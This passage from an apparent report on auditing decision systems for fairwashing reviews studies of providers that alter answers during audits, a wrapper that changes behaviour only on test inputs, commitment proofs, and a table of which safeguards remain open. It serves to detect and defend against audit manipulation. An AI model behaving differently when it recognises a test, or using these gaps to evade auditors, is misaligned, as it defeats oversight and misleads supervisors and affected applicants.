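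An auditor can also compare a platform's answers with the auditor's own expectations. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers a platform that wants its answers to look fair without raising suspicion. The platform's best strategy is to start with its real answers and change as few as possible to make them fair. The auditor privately decides in advance which models would be plausible, and treats answers that none of them would give as suspect. This works only while the platform cannot learn what the auditor expects. An honest platform with an unusual model could also look suspect.

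Auditors can also look for inconsistencies between two sources of answers, neither of which has to be perfect. For a bank, a second source might be the decisions that applicants report to a consumer group. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested this approach on census records, with a provider that manipulated its answers until the impact ratio reached at least 0.80, the conventional warning level in New York's hiring audits. The method detected the main form of manipulation 70 per cent of the time, randomly scattered changes 80 per cent of the time and shifted scores 57 per cent of the time.

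Commitments could offer stronger protection. If applicants and the supervisor both checked their proofs against the same published commitment, the bank could not use one model for customers and another for the audit. The bank would still have to produce a proof for each real decision, and how much computation this takes is so far known only for very small models.

None of these comparisons would expose a wrapper that runs all the time and reacts only to altered files. A customer and a supervisor who submitted the same file would get the same answer, and the model would match its commitment. The supervisor would have to find the wrapper by testing how the model treats altered files, as Carmichael and Scheirer did, or avoid triggering it by using only real files.

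The table sets these safeguards against the three routes to a better score.

| Safeguard | Choosing a flattering explanation | Changing how the model handles test inputs | Choosing the metric's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmichael and Scheirer's detector | Open | Detects the original attack; untested against a provider that knows the detector | Open |
| FRAUD-Detect | Limits how much unfairness a surrogate can hide | Open | Open |
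| ExpProof | Closed after the commitment, open before it | Stops the provider swapping models; open if the committed model reacts to tests | Open, since it fixes LIME's settings and not the auditor's metric |
| Direct tests of decisions | Closed for system-wide questions; individual letters remain unchecked | Open if the model recognises the test | Closed if the auditor designs the test |
| Comparing audit answers with expectations or a second source | Open | Can detect answers changed for the audit; misses a permanent wrapper | Open |
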